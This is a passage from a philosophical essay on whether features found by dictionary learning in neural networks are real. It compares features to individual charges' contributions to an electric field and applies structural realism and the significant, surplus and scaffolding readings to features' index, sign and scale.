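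The activation vector x corresponds more closely to the electric field than a feature does. We can measure x directly, every later layer responds to it, and it appears in the network's equations. Features are more like individual charges' contributions to the field. A test charge responds only to the total, so measuring the field at one point does not tell us how many charges produced it. We can settle the question for electricity by finding the charges and moving one away, but nobody has a separate way of finding the sources in a network.

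### Three positions on features

Some researchers have hoped that features are the network's own units. Paulo and Belrose quote Nelson Elhage and co-workers, who wrote in 2022 about a method that could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". Chris Olah suggested in 2023 that listing every feature might let researchers check safety properties, for instance that a model will never lie. Such a check needs a complete list, because an incomplete one might leave out a feature for deception. According to Paulo and Belrose, these hopes seem to presuppose that a network has a unique, objective decomposition.

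Paulo and Belrose consider a dictionary a useful way to divide up activation space. Sharkey and colleagues note that there is no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and that the idea of superposition may be fundamentally valid or merely useful. They add that research can make progress even when its concepts are confused.

About half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders for GPT-2 recurred in nearly every run, which would be surprising if features were only a convenience. Hardly any recurred when GPT-2 had random weights, so the recurrence must depend largely on something that GPT-2 learned in training, and not just on the runs having the same objective and similar data. This is the best evidence for realism about features, but it supports realism only about the stable ones and gives no support to the hope of a complete list.

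The third position would be that features are real only in their relations to one another. Ontic structural realists developed this view for physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* distinguishes several versions. In the most radical version, there are no individual things, only relations. Critics object that a relation needs something to relate. One reply is that the things related always turn out, on closer analysis, to be relational structures themselves.

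The radical version has little appeal for features. Part of its motivation is that electrons can share all their properties, which makes it doubtful that they are individuals, but features do not have this problem.

Michael Esfeld's moderate version is more plausible here. On this view, things exist, but all their properties are relations to other things. A feature's strength on an input relates it to that input, and its direction affects the network only through the weights that act on it. Sharkey and colleagues note that the arrangement of features seems to reflect meaning and function, which an unstructured list of features cannot explain. In the time-of-year example, we learn more from the circle that the directions form than from any one direction on it.

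But some changes of weights that preserve the network's function alter the relations between directions. The change that turned (3,4) into (3,0.4) also raised that vector's cosine with (1,0) from 0.6 to 0.99. Someone who believes that only invariant relations are real must therefore decide whether a relation has to be invariant within one network or across all networks that compute the same function.

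Another version suits the unstable features. James Ladyman and Don Ross regard objects as pragmatic devices that agents use to orient themselves and to build approximate representations of the world. Either of the two dictionaries for the time of year would help us find our way around the circle, so we could be realists about the circle and treat the directions as devices.

### The three readings applied to features

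The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers can read any quantity in a theory, not only a gauge potential, as significant, surplus or scaffolding. Under its test, a quantity is significant if removing it would make the theory worse at describing and explaining.

A feature's index, its position in the list, is surplus structure because we can describe a dictionary of features as an unordered set. It is harder to treat the gauge potential as surplus, because nobody has found a generally accepted way to state all gauge theories without potentials.

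A feature's scale is also surplus structure, unless the feature coincides with a single neuron. In that case, the network stores a coefficient that matters to a theory of how this particular network computes, but not to a theory of what it computes.

If a dictionary's coefficients can be positive or negative, the choice of which end of a line to call positive is arbitrary. In a dictionary that forbids negative coefficients, a feature's direction amounts to a claim about which end of the line carries the concept. That claim is substantive and can be false, for example when the dictionary splits a single scale from hot to cold into two features.

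All three readings of the feature itself remain open. The scaffolding reading is easy to defend in one way, because we can already state the theory without features. We can predict everything the network does from its weights and activation vectors, and more accurately than from any dictionary. On the surplus reading, we do claim that the network has certain parts when we talk about features, but these parts have no effect because later layers respond only to x.

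This argument would also make temperature redundant, because the positions and velocities of a gas's molecules predict everything that its temperature predicts. Yet temperature helps us explain how gases behave. McGinn makes a similar point against Nozick when he asks whether atoms are more objective than molecules. A feature can depend entirely on the activation vectors and still be significant if it explains something that a list of activations and weights leaves unclear.

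We have good reason to think a feature is significant if it recurs across runs, matches facts outside the network and changes the output predictably when we ablate it. A feature that appears in one run out of a hundred, and whose removal hardly affects the predictions, is probably incidental. The contributions of both are invariant under changes of order, sign and scale, so invariance does not distinguish them.
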